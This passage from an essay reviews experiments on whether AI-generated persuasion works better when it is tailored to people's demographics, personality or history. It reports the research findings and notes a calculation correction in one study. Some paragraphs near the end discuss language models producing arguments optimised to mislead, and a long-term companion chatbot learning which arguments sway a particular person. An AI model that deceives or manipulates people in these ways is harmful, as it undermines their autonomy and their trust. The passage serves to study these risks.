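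The best-known result in favour of personalisation has become weaker. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents demographic information about them. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than human opponents without it. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of using GPT-4, and human opponents who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

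The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The original paper reported that difference as significant, but in *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that they made a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the information, but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = 0.07). Tailoring may well have helped, but the study had too few debates to show it.

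Experiments that match messages to people's psychological profiles have had more positive results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the recipient's profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. This effect remained after allowing for how good each ad was and how generously each person rated ads, so it is an interaction between ad and person in the model's sense. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage persisted even when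 a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

The benefit of matching ads to people's personalities seems small, though. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford points out that differences between ads and between people were far larger than the effect of matching in the study by Simchon and colleagues. A campaign would have gained more by finding a better ad than by matching its existing ones.

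### When a mismatch does harm

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared matched, generic and mismatched messages in the same experiments. Participants read six fundraising posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. The matched posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and the mismatched ones suited someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

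In the first study, with 658 people, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, but mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The difference between matched and generic posts was about a quarter of a cent.

The AI's posts were the same in both studies, so better AI writing can't explain why matching helped only in the second. The second study used new human posts, written by members of the public for people like themselves, with bonuses for raising the most money. In the first study, behavioural scientists wrote the human posts for all kinds of people. Stafford warns that campaign staff tend to mistake what works on them for what works on voters who are less political and less cosmopolitan. The same habit could help writers whose readers are like them.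 But this is only a guess, because the benefit of matching did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

People's ratings of the AI's posts were more consistent, with the same pattern in both studies. In the second, they rated matched and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and mismatched posts at 4.55. Tailoring had lowered the ratings from mismatched readers without raising those from matched readers. If Caffier and colleagues had left out the generic posts, matching would have looked clearly beneficial.

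The abortion positions in *Disagreement Spillovers* worked in much the same way. A generic message may do well because it contains little that anyone would object to. A persuader that has information about its audience can add a reference to faith or politics, but this helps only a little if the audience likes the reference and hurts more if the persuader has misjudged them.

Tailoring can also make a message worse even when it uses correct information. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of using a language model to answer abusive comments on Reddit. Some gave the model ten of the user's earlier comments or a summary of twenty. Simple prompts that combined this history with the preceding conversation improved ratings of the replies, while several other methods lowered them. With 36 methods, a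 few would probably look good by chance, and the ratings came from crowdworkers rather than the people who wrote the abuse. The paper also cites a field experiment in which replies adapted to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

The table compares what each persuader knew and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What the persuader knew | Outcome | Benefit over untailored messages |
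|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion, reasons and up to nine other details | Change of opinion | Small but clear |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ten attributes | Change of opinion | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic details | Agreement after a debate | Uncertain |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Ratings of ads | Clear |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Donations | In one study of two |
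| Cima and colleagues | Ten to twenty earlier comments | Crowdworkers' ratings | For a few methods |

Of these studies, the ones that measured changes of opinion found little or no benefit, and the clearest benefit was in ratings. People may simply like messages that seem meant for them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't prefer the AI's matched donation posts. Personality may also be more useful to a persuader than age or party, but nobody seems to have compared them in one large experiment on opinions.

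*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people chose AI ads over human ones 51.1% of the time when both matched their personality, and 59.1% of the time when the ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority. Both figures compare AI with human writers, so they show that the AI had a larger lead with general techniques, but not whether those techniques work better than personalisation.

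### Long acquaintance, other languages and misleading arguments

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts warn against reading too much into their null result, because they tested one model with one kind of prompt and their finding may be a lower bound on what personalisation can do. The persuaders in these experiments also knew very little about the people they were trying to persuade. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year could know which sources she trusts and which arguments have changed her mind before. Reward models adapted to individuals are one way to use such a record, but language models have so far drawn many wrong conclusions from people's real chat histories.

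Repeated contact would let a persuader measure directly which kinds of argument work best on a particular person. Suppose personal stories move one listener 5 points more than statistics do, while her ratings otherwise vary by 15 points from one conversation to the next. After ten conversations of each kind, on different topics, the persuader would correctly identify which kind moves her more about 77% of the time. A daily companion could reach that accuracy in three weeks, while most experiments give the persuader only one or two conversations with each person.

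A persuader might also adapt to a listener's reactions as they happen. In the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, a chatbot with access to people's heart rate and pupil size moved opinions by an extra 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. It also asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, so its more assertive style may explain the larger shift. Giving the chatbot someone else's measurements, with the same instructions, would show whether it was adapting to the listener.

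Seventeen of the 24 people in that experiment spoke Mandarin, which is unusual in this research. The seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) recruited mainly in English-speaking countries, and only one of their 12 comparisons involved personalisation. Coppock's evidence is American, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited in Britain. Democrats and Republicans disagree politically, but an argument that works on both has still only been tested on people who share much of the same news, schooling and institutions. Arguments may transfer less well between countries, since the effects of television debates differed from one country to another.

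Experts are also largely untested. The policy professionals who read the flat-tax article changed their opinions about half as much as the online workers did, which suggests that expertise reduces the effect of persuasion but doesn't eliminate it. However, they were giving an opinion about a policy, and nobody measured whether they would catch a false claim that the online workers missed.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns arguments optimised to mislead, because most of these experiments used ordinary persuasive messages. Arguments optimised to mislead one group might exploit errors that only that group makes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, though, the misleading habits carried over to most of the evaluators. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, every demographic group's ranking also differed substantially from one based on the logical quality of the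 arguments, which is consistent with people of different ages and politics overrating some of the same bad arguments.

For misleading arguments, what people know may matter more than their party or personality. An argument that quotes a passage but omits the sentence reversing its meaning could fool most people who haven't read the passage, whatever their politics, but few who remember it. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which the effects of language models' deceptive arguments varied with people's knowledge of the topic. The targeting experiments would mostly have missed this because they sorted people by personal characteristics and beliefs rather than by knowledge.
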